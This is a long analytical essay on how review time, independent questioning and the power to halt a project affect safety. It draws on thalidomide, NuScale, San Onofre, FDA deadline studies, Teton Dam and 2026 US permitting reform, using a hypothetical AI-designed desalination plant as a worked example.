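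The American thalidomide cases happened because the FDA's review delayed the drug's sale but didn't prevent its use. At the time, companies could hand out an unapproved drug for testing without the FDA's permission. Merrell had supplied more than 1,000 doctors, but the FDA had a list of only thirty or forty. About ten of the 17 cases came from these trial supplies, and the rest from pills that families had obtained overseas.

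Almost fifteen months passed between the application and the news from Germany. Another year spent reviewing the same four volumes would not have revealed the birth defects, because Merrell had no data on early pregnancy and the drug did little visible harm to the mothers. Kelsey's questions mattered because they identified what was missing and, under the 60-day rule, kept the drug off the market until the evidence arrived from German families.

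### What happens when nobody goes first

Thalidomide's danger took a long time to recognise, even though many people were taking it. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, an employee of the German manufacturer took samples home to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, almost five years before the drug was withdrawn. A single case could have had many causes, and doctors looked for a cause only after they saw a cluster of cases.

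Kelsey's review protected Americans because thalidomide came late to the American market. Merrell hoped to be selling the drug by Christmas 1960, about three years after the German launch. Recognising the danger took about four years from that launch, so the review had to delay sales by only about one more year. If Merrell had applied in 1957, at the time of the German launch, the same fifteen months of questions would have ended by early 1959, before the British letter that Kelsey read was written. American pharmacies could then have sold thalidomide for more than two years before anyone recognised the danger.

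A design-only AI could give the same desalination design to a hundred cities in the same week. If every city takes five years to build it, all the plants start up at about the same time, and no city can learn from another's experience. A five-year delay that applies to everyone therefore provides no more evidence from use than a five-day delay. If one city built its plant three years ahead of the rest, the others could learn from it, but that city would take the risk of going first.

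Whoever goes second also needs accurate information about who went first. A German researcher, H. Weicker, was looking for the cause of the deformities and wrote to medical centres in the United States to ask whether they had seen an increase. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. Weicker believed that thalidomide was on sale throughout the country, so the lack of cases elsewhere suggested that the drug was not the cause. But most Americans had never had access to it, which made the Cincinnati cases strong evidence that it was. Engineers investigating a blackout could make the same mistake if they did not know which other plants used the same restart logic.

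Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, told the FDA that the drug was so widely used that any problem in pregnancy would already have been found. Doctors in Germany had already noticed more deformed babies but had not yet connected them to the drug.

### NuScale's boron problem

Reviewers can also find a danger that nobody has yet experienced. The clearest example comes from the NRC's design review of NuScale's small reactor.

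Reactors of this type have boron dissolved in their cooling water, which absorbs neutrons and slows the chain reaction. In some accidents, water in a NuScale reactor would boil, condense on cooler surfaces and flow back towards the core. Boron mostly stays behind when water boils, so the returning water would contain very little. If enough of this diluted water reached the core at once, the chain reaction could restart and damage the fuel.

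Members of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), whose role recent reforms have cut back, pressed the issue in early 2020. NuScale's internal report on the problem is dated 27 February 2020 and came after the committee's meetings, according to an NRC reply to a dissenting staff member. By then the NRC's staff were almost three years into their 41-month technical review. The application ran to 12,000 pages, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*.

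The general hazard was already known. A NuScale filing refers to an existing NRC safety issue about boron-free water entering the core of an ordinary pressurised-water reactor after a small leak. But somebody had to ask how the same thing could happen in a reactor with a different layout. The committee may have been more likely to ask because it had changed how it worked. Slides published by the NRC show that the committee planned to study a few subjects that cut across the whole design, including boron dilution, instead of working chapter by chapter. The boron problem involves chemistry, water flow, valves and nuclear physics, so a specialist reading one chapter could easily have missed it.

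NuScale changed the design to put more boron into the returning water. In April 2020 a committee member, José March-Leuba, objected that the fix depended on ten valves all working and called them "10 single failure points", according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*. In June the committee told the NRC that it could not reach a final conclusion on safety until the problem was resolved.

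The problem was only partly resolved. At a July meeting, one committee member said that the changes dealt with one of the reactor's cooling modes and that concern was moving to the rest, according to an NRC transcript. An NRC staff member argued in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation* that the changes made no significant difference once the emergency cooling system had started. The committee, the ACRS, completed its review that month with its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020). It found reasonable assurance that the reactor would be safe, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*, but asked to see later how operators would recover from an accident without pushing diluted water into the core. In October, March-Leuba's *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (2020) still recommended ways to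 evaluate the extra risk.

If the NRC had stopped after 30 months, the original design would probably have gone forward with the flaw, so the length of the review helped. But the staff and the company had worked on the design for those 30 months without resolving the problem. The committee's question seems to have mattered more than the extra months, although nobody can know whether the committee would have asked it in the first year.

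### San Onofre's steam generators

Long preparation did much less good at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water around them. The plant's owner, Southern California Edison, formed a team in November 2001 to study replacing the generators in two reactors, and in September 2004 it chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build them. The new generators went into service in April 2010 at Unit 2 and February 2011 at Unit 3. On 31 January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 leaked.

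Inspectors found that more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. According to the NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), errors in the computer modelling had led the designers to underestimate how fast steam would move near the top of the generators. The steam made the tubes vibrate, and the bars meant to steady them did not grip firmly enough.

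Edison audited its supplier, Mitsubishi, in November 2004, inspected it again in March 2005, and required extra oversight of how the company controlled its designs. Two more audits found further problems, and Edison kept the extra oversight until May 2006. In 2009 a pressure test exposed cracked welds in the Unit 3 generators, and the repairs took until April 2010. None of these checks revealed the modelling error, and engineers did not find it in the extra year that the repairs gave them before Unit 3 started.

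The NRC never did a full licence review of the new generators. Its rule on "changes, tests and experiments" lets the owner of a licensed plant modify it without prior approval if the owner judges that the change passes eight criteria. These concern whether the change might affect the basis on which the NRC originally licensed the plant. For example, the owner needs approval if it departs from the safety calculation methods described in its licensing documents. Edison concluded that it needed approval only for some related changes, such as new standards for inspecting and repairing tubes.

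The rule does not test whether a new design works. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) explain in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* that the owner must have people other than the original designers verify the design before applying the eight criteria. Nobody recognised the error during that verification, so Edison did not consider it when applying the criteria. NRC inspectors looked at Edison's evaluation in 2009 and found nothing wrong, but they checked a sample of the paperwork and did not redo the steam calculations.

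People disagree about whether a full review would have caught the flaw. The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated the question in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). A former NRC official told the investigators that a full review might have found it, according to Utility Dive. Edison maintained that even the correct computer code would not have predicted this kind of wear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials rejected some changes to crippled San Onofre generators* (2013). Its claim has some merit, although the company had an obvious interest in making it. Dapas and colleagues describe the event as the first known case of tubes becoming unstable in this direction. Engineers had assumed that preventing the more common sideways vibration would prevent this one too, and the NRC's guidance on tube vibration was vague.

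However, Dapas and colleagues also found signs that the steam conditions in the new generators were outside the range in which other plants had run successfully. A reviewer could have noticed that without having heard of this form of vibration. The NRC's staff proposed a standard check in which reviewers would first ask whether a generator resembles proven designs, and would study the calculations in detail if it does not. This could work well for AI-generated designs, because a reviewer doesn't need to know what might go wrong to ask how a plan differs from anything already running.

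Less than a year of use revealed a problem that a decade of preparation had not. Starting one unit early produces evidence only if somebody inspects it before the next one starts. Unit 2 started ten months before Unit 3 and should have given some warning, but nobody examined its tubes until its first scheduled inspection, which was under way when Unit 3 leaked. Even then, engineers needed extra tests to find similar wear in two of Unit 2's tubes.

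The leak did not harm the public. A radiation monitor detected it, and operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated that the release exposed a member of the public to about 0.00005 millirem, against a legal limit of 100 a year. But the replacement had cost at least $780 million, and in June 2013 Edison announced that it would permanently close both reactors.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

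Famous cases don't reliably show how often longer review helps. Drug approvals allow a more systematic test because there are hundreds of them and regulators record many of the problems that emerge after approval.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The agency had to decide on nine out of ten applications by a deadline, which was originally twelve months for most drugs and later ten. The deadline for priority drugs was six months. If the agency missed the target, it risked losing some of the funding for its reviewers.

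Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. They counted drugs that the FDA had withdrawn or given a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label. The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, said that the FDA had missed many itself, and published corrected figures along with the raw data. The gap narrowed, but 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline still had serious problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others.

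Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably. The corrections cut the ratio between the groups from nearly five down to three.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) began by showing that the deadlines had changed the FDA's behaviour. Among priority drugs still awaiting approval, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines.

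They then compared the later history of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Those estimates are very uncertain, as the standard errors imply 95 per cent ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals.

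*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017), a later study, examined different drugs and defined safety problems more broadly. It covered all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and the FDA's public safety announcements up to February 2017. About 32 per cent of the drugs had at least one such event, and the median time from approval to the first was 4.2 years. Drugs approved near a deadline had events at 1.9 times the rate of others.

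| Study | Drugs | Problems counted | Near the deadline, compared with other approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 study, as first published | Approved 1993 to 2005 | Withdrawals and black-box warnings | 14% against 3% |
| 2008 study, corrected | 88 near the deadline, 226 others | Withdrawals and black-box warnings | 15% against 5% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | New black-box warnings | 3.27 times the odds |
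| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | Safety withdrawals | 6.92 times the odds |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 | Withdrawals, boxed warnings and safety announcements | 1.9 times the rate |

The pattern is fairly consistent, but it is not evidence that longer reviews are safer. If they were, a drug approved in month ten of a ten-month review period should be safer than one approved in month seven. Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events, probably because simple, convincing applications get through quickly and difficult ones take longer. Anyone who compared long and short reviews without accounting for this difference could wrongly conclude that longer review makes drugs more dangerous.

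Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers rush the final steps when a deadline is close. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff said they hurried to settle the wording of labels at the end. Outside expert committees also reviewed a smaller share of drugs after the deadlines took effect. The evidence that they reviewed fewer of the drugs approved right at the deadline is weaker, because the result was statistically significant in only one of two models. A new black-box warning may therefore sometimes concern a known risk that reviewers left off the original label, rather than one they failed to discover.

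Hard cases could also explain part of the pattern. A drug with doubtful safety data gives reviewers more to argue about, so they are more likely to decide just before the deadline. That drug may also have more problems later, however long the review takes. Carpenter and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by matching each drug approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times, but they acknowledge that matching cannot remove differences nobody recorded.

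### How much comes from time, questions and use

The studies are clearest about evidence that comes from use. Downing and colleagues noted that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Among the drugs in their study that had a safety event, the first event typically came more than four years after approval, when many more people had taken the drug for much longer. If the FDA had held each application for those four years without further study, most of that evidence would not have existed.

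The corrected 2008 figures also allow a rough estimate of how many problems haste could explain. If rushing caused the entire difference between the two groups, then without it 5 per cent of the near-deadline drugs would have had serious problems instead of 15 per cent, and about 15 problem drugs would have reached patients instead of roughly 24. Avoiding rushed reviews would therefore be worthwhile, but most of the serious problems in this sample arose for other reasons.

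Separating the effect of reading time from that of better questions is much harder. A reviewer who is not rushed has more hours to read and is also more likely to consult an outside committee, which may ask something new. The deadline studies record when the FDA approved each drug but not which questions reviewers asked. NuScale and San Onofre suggest that questions matter a great deal, but they are only two cases, and both are famous because of how they turned out. They also fit poorly with the earlier model's constant detection rate, because reviewers made little progress on the crucial flaw for years, and then a committee meeting or a leaking tube exposed it within weeks.

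An experiment could separate the effect of more time from the effect of new questions. Researchers could hide known faults in a set of plans and randomly assign some reviewers twice as much time, others a list of questions from a different field, and the rest neither. If the new questions helped reviewers find more faults but the extra time did not, longer review alone would be a poor safeguard. Plans for desalination plants would suit this test well because engineers could insert faults of known difficulty at little cost.

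These studies count only the dangers that someone has found. A drug that causes a few extra heart attacks among elderly patients may never get a warning, because doctors expect some heart attacks in that group. A widely used drug also tends to get more safety warnings than an equally dangerous one that few people take. The count depends, too, on which safety actions are included. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, or 69 per cent, but most of these actions were ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Only two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. A higher count can mean more danger, closer monitoring or a lower threshold for acting.

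Comparing two independent reviews can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose team A finds 10 flaws in a plan, team B finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. Team B found 4 of team A's 10, so it seems to catch about 40 per cent of flaws. If its 8 are 40 per cent of the total, the plan has about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, which leaves about 6. This estimate is reliable only if the teams tend to miss different flaws. The engineers at San Onofre shared an assumption about which way tubes would vibrate, and a second team with the same training would probably have shared it too.

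## Whether a project can still be stopped once the danger is seen

The toy model assumes that a discovery always stops the project and that stopping takes twelve months no matter when it begins. Neither assumption held for Teton Dam in eastern Idaho, which collapsed on 5 June 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Environmental groups had sued to block its construction, government geologists had questioned its safety, and the agency that built it had nearly lost another dam in much the same way in 1965.

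### Teton Dam

The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds dams and canals in the western United States, planned Teton Dam as a 305-foot earth embankment. The canyon's volcanic rock was full of open cracks. In a 1969 trial, engineers pumped cement grout into the rock and found the top 70 feet so leaky that sealing it all would cost too much. They decided instead to cut a narrow, steep-sided trench through it, pack the trench with windblown silt and inject a curtain of grout underneath. Silt washes away easily in running water, but according to *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam*, a paper based partly on interviews with former staff, the trench won a design award for saving money.

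Opponents of the Teton Dam sued in September 1971, before the Bureau of Reclamation had hired a builder. The court refused their requests for an injunction, and the Bureau awarded the main contract that December, according to Stene's *Teton Basin Project* (1996). Time's *Teton* reported that Shirley Pytlak, a geologist who had worked for the Bureau, testified in the case that the dam might leak through very porous rock. That was close to what eventually happened. But the court had to decide whether the environmental impact statement was adequate, not whether the dam would hold. In January 1974 it ruled that the statement was adequate, and the appeals court upheld the ruling that December in an opinion by Judge Sneed. By then builders had been working on the embankment for more than a year.

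Meanwhile, geologists from the US Geological Survey (USGS) had been mapping the region. Stene dates their memo to the Bureau to January 1973 and quotes its warning that "safety of Teton Dam project is of immediate concern". According to GAO's *Actions Needed To Increase The Safety Of Dams* (1977), the Bureau received a draft USGS report in July 1973, six months after the memo if both dates are right. GAO's summary of the report mentions frequent earthquakes and a possible fault beside the dam, but its wording is less urgent than the memo's.

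The Bureau treated the report as information that needed no reply. Its engineers already knew about the earthquakes. They drilled one angled hole to look for the fault, examined the excavations and canyon walls, and found no sign of it. A USGS official told GAO that the geologists had not expected a reply and would not have been qualified to judge the Bureau's engineering.

The Bureau was apparently right about earthquakes. In *Failure of Teton Dam*, an independent panel (Chadwick, Casagrande and colleagues, 1976) found no evidence that earthquakes had contributed to the failure. Water had moved through the cracked rock, reached the silt in the trench and carried it away from the inside. The geologists had good reason to worry about the site, but they had named the wrong danger, and the Bureau could answer their warning without looking closely at the trench.

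The Bureau had a better warning from its own Fontenelle Dam in Wyoming, also built on cracked rock, which sprang a large leak while filling in 1965. Few of the Bureau's engineers heard the details. When excavation at Teton exposed wide fissures, designers considered ways to treat them, but the construction office objected to changing the trench, and managers in Denver backed the office. In 1974 somebody proposed spraying the trench walls with concrete, and the managers dismissed the idea without recording why.

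The designers had also wanted to fill the reservoir slowly, with the main outlet ready to release water if something went wrong. But the power plant contract required the builder to test the turbines in May 1976, when the reservoir would still have been nearly empty on the designers' schedule. To avoid a claim for late testing, the engineers agreed to start filling in October 1975, while the main outlet was closed for construction. Spring meltwater then flowed in faster than the smaller outlet could release it, and the reservoir twice rose more than four feet in a day, although the original limit was one foot.

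In May, water in some of the observation wells beside the dam rose faster than the reservoir. The staff on site had no criteria for judging the readings and sent them to Denver on the usual monthly schedule. The readings arrived the day after the dam failed. The designers told GAO that, if they had seen the readings earlier, they would probably have investigated and might have opened the main outlet.

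At about seven in the morning on 5 June, staff saw muddy water coming out of the rock. The main outlet was nearly finished, but contractors were still painting inside it, and opening it would have taken six to eight hours. The dam collapsed at 11:57, so even if somebody had started clearing the outlet at seven, it would have opened one to three hours too late. Nobody went to prepare it until about eleven. Opening it would not have saved the dam that day anyway, because the Bureau estimated that both outlets together could have lowered the reservoir by only about a foot a day.

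Most accounts give eleven deaths, though Chadwick and colleagues give 14. The government eventually paid $322 million in claims.

Fontenelle Dam survived because its outlets could lower the reservoir by nearly four feet a day and its leak grew more slowly than Teton's. Its main outlet had five times the capacity of the main outlet at Teton. The designers chose that size because a large outlet with a small spillway was cheaper, not to prepare for emergencies.

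Stopping Teton Dam would have cost least before December 1971, while no builder had a contract, but the strongest reason to stop it came later, when the fissures were visible. The last good opportunity was October 1975, before the reservoir began to fill. Chadwick and colleagues concluded that filling it more slowly would only have postponed a similar failure, so once filling began, the Bureau would have had to empty the reservoir and fix the design.

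### Why projects keep going

At a congressional hearing after the collapse, Representative Leo Ryan asked whether dams acquire a momentum of their own. Harold Arthur, the Bureau's director of design and construction, conceded that the Bureau had often dropped projects before construction but had never stopped a dam once construction began.

Some of this momentum is rational. Suppose, using invented figures, that the desalination plant costs $600 million, is worth $700 million to the city, and has a flaw that could cause a blackout costing the region $2 billion. Nobody can fix the flaw, so the city must either continue or abandon the plant. Before financing, with $20 million spent, continuing would gain the city $120 million before counting the blackout, so abandoning the plant makes sense if the chance of a blackout is above 6 per cent. Halfway through construction, only $300 million remains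 to be spent and cancelling the contracts would cost perhaps $60 million in penalties, which raises the threshold to 23 per cent. Once the plant is finished, the threshold is 35 per cent, ignoring running costs. A 10 per cent risk would therefore justify abandoning the plant before the loan is signed, but not halfway through construction.

Escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in, adds to this. The psychologist Barry Staw tested it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by asking business students to invest a company's research money in one of two divisions. After learning that the first investment had gone badly, students who had made it themselves gave that division more money in the second round than students who had taken over someone else's choice. So the person who approved a plan is a poor choice to decide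 whether to abandon it. The Bureau mostly reviewed its own designs, and even after the dam collapsed, Arthur sat on the Interior Department's six-member group that investigated the failure. The group's report, *Failure of Teton Dam* (Eikenberry, Arthur and colleagues, 1977), did recommend an independent board for every major dam, during construction as well as design.

Contracts can distort decisions long before anyone considers cancelling a project. At Teton Dam, a possible claim over turbine tests was enough to change the filling schedule, though the claim was presumably small compared with the cost of the dam. An AI-generated plan for a large plant might involve dozens of such contracts, each with its own deadlines and penalties, and the engineer who finds the flaw may never have seen any of them.

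Authority over Teton was also divided. Designers in Denver answered to one senior official and the construction staff to another, and the principal designer spent 16 hours on site during construction. The people who could interpret the well readings were hundreds of miles from those who took them. Either group could object to a change, but halting the work would have required both groups to agree, along with managers who were watching the budget.

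Approval also shifts the burden of proof from the builder, who has to satisfy somebody that the plan is safe enough, to objectors, who usually have to show that it is not. The matter was closed when the Bureau failed to find the fault that the USGS geologists suspected. Nobody required the Bureau to demonstrate that the silt would stay in the trench. The Federal Power Commission made private companies that applied to build major hydroelectric dams hire an independent board to review the whole design, but the Bureau, as a federal agency, did not need the commission's licence.

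The Army Corps of Engineers did pause work on its Ririe Dam, which stands near the Teton site on similar volcanic rock. The Corps hired one contractor to excavate the foundation and left the contract for the dam itself until later. When the rock turned out worse than expected, the Corps delayed construction for a year, redesigned the embankment and added more than $4 million to a project budgeted at $11 million. Ririe has performed well since. A single chain of command at the Corps oversaw both design and construction, and some of the changes came from headquarters reviewers who visited the site. But the separate contracts probably mattered at least as much, because no dam builder was on site yet to claim damages for idle machinery.

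### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a general form of this problem. People can easily change a technology early on, when they cannot yet foresee its harms, but by the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised people to prefer choices that are easy to reverse and to keep looking for evidence that those choices were mistaken.

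Teton fits this only in part. The Bureau found the worst fissures after it had committed itself, as the dilemma predicts, but it already knew from the 1969 trial that the rock leaked, and from Fontenelle what a leak could do. Ririe suggests that agencies can ease the dilemma by paying for the most informative work, such as digging out the foundation, before they sign the contracts that make change expensive.

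The restart fault in the desalination plant hardly fits the dilemma, because better review could catch it while it is still cheap to fix. Damage to seagrass from salty waste water fits much better, since the city would probably depend on the plant's water by the time anyone noticed the damage.

### Who has the power to stop a project

American law gives some people the power to halt a dangerous project or product, but what they must prove varies greatly:

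| Power | Who can use it | What somebody has to show | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold on a drug trial | FDA | An unreasonable and significant risk to patients, or too little information to judge the risk | As little as a day |
| Inspections before a reactor loads fuel | NRC | The company must show that the reactor meets every criterion in its licence | No time, because the reactor cannot start without approval |
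| Court injunction | A person or group the project would harm | Usually a likely breach of the law and harm that money could not repair | Days for an emergency order, often years for a final ruling |
| Withdrawal of a marketed drug | FDA, or the company voluntarily | Evidence that the drug is unsafe or does not work | Days if the company agrees, possibly years if it does not |

The FDA can impose a clinical hold by telephone, and the trial stays stopped until the company deals with the agency's concerns. Once a drug is on the market, the FDA must offer the company a hearing before withdrawing approval. It proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in October 2020 and did not finish until April 2023. The dispute was mainly about whether Makena worked, so the FDA would presumably have moved faster against a clear danger. The health secretary can also suspend a drug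 at once if it poses an "imminent hazard", but has hardly ever done so. The best-known case is phenformin, a diabetes drug, in 1977.

The reactor inspections are a hold point, so the reactor stays shut until the question is decided, whereas builders can normally carry on while a court considers an injunction. At Teton, the trial came 21 months after the first complaint, and the appeal ended in 1974, 39 months after the complaint. Even a successful challenge may only pause a project. In 1974, the Supreme Court halted Warm Springs Dam in California until the Corps had added to its environmental study, according to ELR's *Warm Springs Dam Task Force v. Gribble* (1980). A lower court later refused a further injunction, and the appeals court agreed. Lawmakers pressing for faster permits in 2026 want to further narrow the power of courts and of agencies that might reopen a permit.

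None of these powers fits the restart fault well. The plant is neither a drug nor a reactor, and a plaintiff would need to find a law that the restart settings break. In practice, the lenders and the grid company are best able to stop the project. The lenders can withhold money, and the grid company can refuse to connect the plant.

### The desalination plant at three dates

Suppose the loan closes in month 30, construction runs from month 34 to month 58, and the plant starts up in month 60. An engineer could find the restart fault in month 20, 46 or 62. The durations below are again invented. Stopping time here means the time needed to agree on a permanent fix and install it.

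| Fault found | Who has to agree | Months before start-up | Stopping time in months | Safety buffer in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before financing, month 20 | Utility, grid company | 40 | 3 | 37 |
| Half-built, month 46 | Also the lenders, builder and controls supplier | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| After start-up, month 62 | Also the authorities responsible for the city's water | None | 18 | −20 |

In month 20 the utility has signed almost no contracts. It asks the AI for a corrected controller, gets one the same day, and spends most of the three months waiting for the grid company to repeat its study.

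By month 46 the AI can still correct the design in a day, but that is now a tiny part of the job. The supplier says it built what the contract specified and wants payment for any change. The builder wants compensation if testing slips, and the lenders won't release the next instalment until their engineer has approved the new software. Suppose it takes three months to argue about whether the fault is real, eight to wait for a new grid study, and five to settle the bill and test the fix. That adds up to sixteen months, so the plant starts up before the fix is ready. The original twelve-month stopping time would have left two months to spare.

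Once the plant is running, the region could lose power on any stormy night. The grid company might be able to disconnect the plant within minutes if its contract allows, but by then the city may have closed its old wells. Disconnecting the plant would immediately leave households short of water to prevent a blackout that might not happen for years. An official who ordered it would be blamed for the shortage and get little credit for preventing the blackout.

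The utility has a much better option for this fault. It could switch off the automatic restart and have operators bring the pumps back by hand, one group at a time. That might take a day to arrange and would mean slightly less water after each voltage sag. It would also work in month 46, if the grid company made it a condition of connecting the plant. The stopping time would then fall from 16 months to a few days, and the parties could argue about the permanent fix while the grid was safe. But somebody must have the authority to order the temporary measure before the parties agree on who is at fault.

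Some flaws have no such remedy. If the waste water turned out to be killing the seagrass, the utility could reduce the damage only by making less drinking water until it had built a longer outfall pipe, which would need its own permits.

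## How legal reform is shortening approvals

President Donald Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The act changed the rules for federal permits, such as the one a longer outfall pipe would need. It is the broadest of several American reforms since 2023 that aim to speed up approvals of infrastructure, reactors and drugs.

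A reform can weaken the safeguard by shortening the lead time, giving reviewers less to examine, or making a project harder to halt once someone finds a danger. For example, if Congress takes away a court's power to halt construction, the project may take as long as before and still be less safe.

### Deadlines for environmental reviews

In June 2023 Congress gave federal agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years to finish a full environmental impact statement. An agency can extend the deadline after consulting the applicant, and the applicant can go to court if the agency is late. The law also capped most impact statements at 150 pages, not counting appendices.

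The two-year limit would cut only two or three months from a typical review, since the median environmental impact statement finished in 2024 had taken 2.2 years. It would cut four years from a review that would have taken six, whether the delay came from the developer running short of money or from somebody finding a problem. In about a third of the slow solar projects that Resources for the Future examined, the extra time was spent on a redesign after reviewers or tribes objected. A plan with an unfamiliar hazard is probably more likely than most to have a slow review.

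The Supreme Court then narrowed what a review has to contain. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on 29 May 2025, it ruled that the impact statement for a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah did not have to cover the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. Judges must also give agencies substantial deference on a statement's scope and detail, according to *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026).

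The ruling would allow the agency to study a blackout caused by the desalination plant's own pumps, because that is not the effect of a separate project. But if the agency chose to look only at the plant's annual electricity use, a court would now probably accept that choice.

The legal scholar Dan Farber wrote in *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026) that these changes had dramatically weakened the law over the previous three years, even before the new act. He found it remarkable that reformers still made weakening it further a top priority.

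### What the permitting act changes

Four senators, two from each party, introduced the act on 30 September 2026 and revised it in November. The Senate put the revised text into an unrelated tax bill, H.R. 2347, and passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November. The House accepted the Senate's text unchanged on 1 December, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Much of the commentary on both sides describes the September draft, which differs from the law on some important points.

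Opponents of an environmental review now have 150 days to sue, down from up to six years. They must allege direct harm to themselves and, for projects whose public comment period falls after the signing, they must have raised the issue during that period. Judges who find the review flawed can only send it back to the agency, and the project may go ahead in the meantime. Joule Post adds that a possible NEPA violation is no longer enough for a preliminary injunction, an order that halts work while a case is pending.

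Cutting the deadline for filing suit from six years to 150 days may not save much time. David Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who strongly opposed the September draft, still considered 150 days more than enough for anyone who had been following a review, because plaintiffs already try to file as soon as they can. Sending cases straight to an appeals court could save more time, since the trial courts used to take about a year, but lawyers cautioned that this did not guarantee faster results, according to Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push*.

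Limiting lawsuits might shorten the average project very little. Joule Post calculates that a lawsuit adds 15 months to the time a solar project takes to begin operating, but that figure comes from the Resources for the Future study before it was corrected. The correction removed almost all of the average difference between projects with and without lawsuits.

The act does much more to reduce the power to stop a project. Suppose the desalination plant gets its federal permit in month 28, and an engineer who lives nearby works out in month 46 that the pumps could destabilise the grid. She is too late to sue, because the 150-day limit ran out in month 33. If she had worked it out in month 30, she could have sued only if she had already raised the issue in her comments, and the published document she would have based them on left out the restart logic. Even if she had sued and won, the builders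 would have carried on while the agency rewrote its study. Her case would have been weak under the old rules too, but a judge who agreed with her could have halted the work.

Lawyers disagree about how much power the courts have left. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, quotes section 1110 of the bill, under which a court may only send a decision back "without vacatur or issuance of an injunction". Some of the bill's supporters had argued that judges could still halt a project under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing federal agencies. Sankar, who has litigated such cases for the government and for the environmental group Earthjustice, replies that opponents already bring every NEPA case under that law, so the new limit covers all of them.

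That reply is convincing for NEPA, but a project may also break other laws. C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that supported the act, paid the law firm Arnold & Porter to analyse the Senate-passed text. The firm concluded that the act mostly preserves the remedies under the laws that govern the permits themselves. If the plant's waste water violated the Clean Water Act, for example, a court could probably still intervene, but no such law covers the restart settings.

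The practical change is also smaller than it would have been a few years ago. Bookbinder points out that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a flawed review, because the agency usually reached the same decision after correcting the review.

Removing the threat of losing a permit in court may still change how agencies behave. In Bookbinder's view, it gives them a huge incentive to put minimal effort into their reviews. It would also weaken deterrence and remove a check on haste. Ruple and Race found that hurried reviews attracted more lawsuits, but construction can now continue even if the agency loses.

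### Fewer reviews, and shorter ones

The act also reduces the number of projects reviewed by narrowing the range of federal actions that require a review and exempting more types of project, according to LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025), a summary of the bill as the Senate passed it. In the September draft, an equivalent state, tribal or other federal review could also replace a NEPA review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026).

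Agencies can also reuse each other's work. The Democrats on ENR and EPW, the two Senate committees that wrote the bill, list a clarification that a review may draw on a federal agency's analysis for a different but similar project. This could avoid much pointless repetition. But suppose twenty cities apply to build the same AI-generated desalination plant. If the first review misses a danger and the other nineteen rely on it, the design has in effect been reviewed only once, even though twenty reviews are on file. Agencies could use the time they save to study the first plant properly, but they are not required to.

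According to Bookbinder, the September draft set penalties for agencies that missed deadlines. Senior career officials would have to spend at least half their working week on putting the delay right, and the agency head could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the review and permits were finished. The November revision kept the travel ban and made clear that it could apply to the head of the Army Corps of Engineers. The revision also appears to add a court-enforceable one-year deadline for federal decisions on projects that need neither an environmental assessment nor an impact statement, according to Earthjustice (2026).

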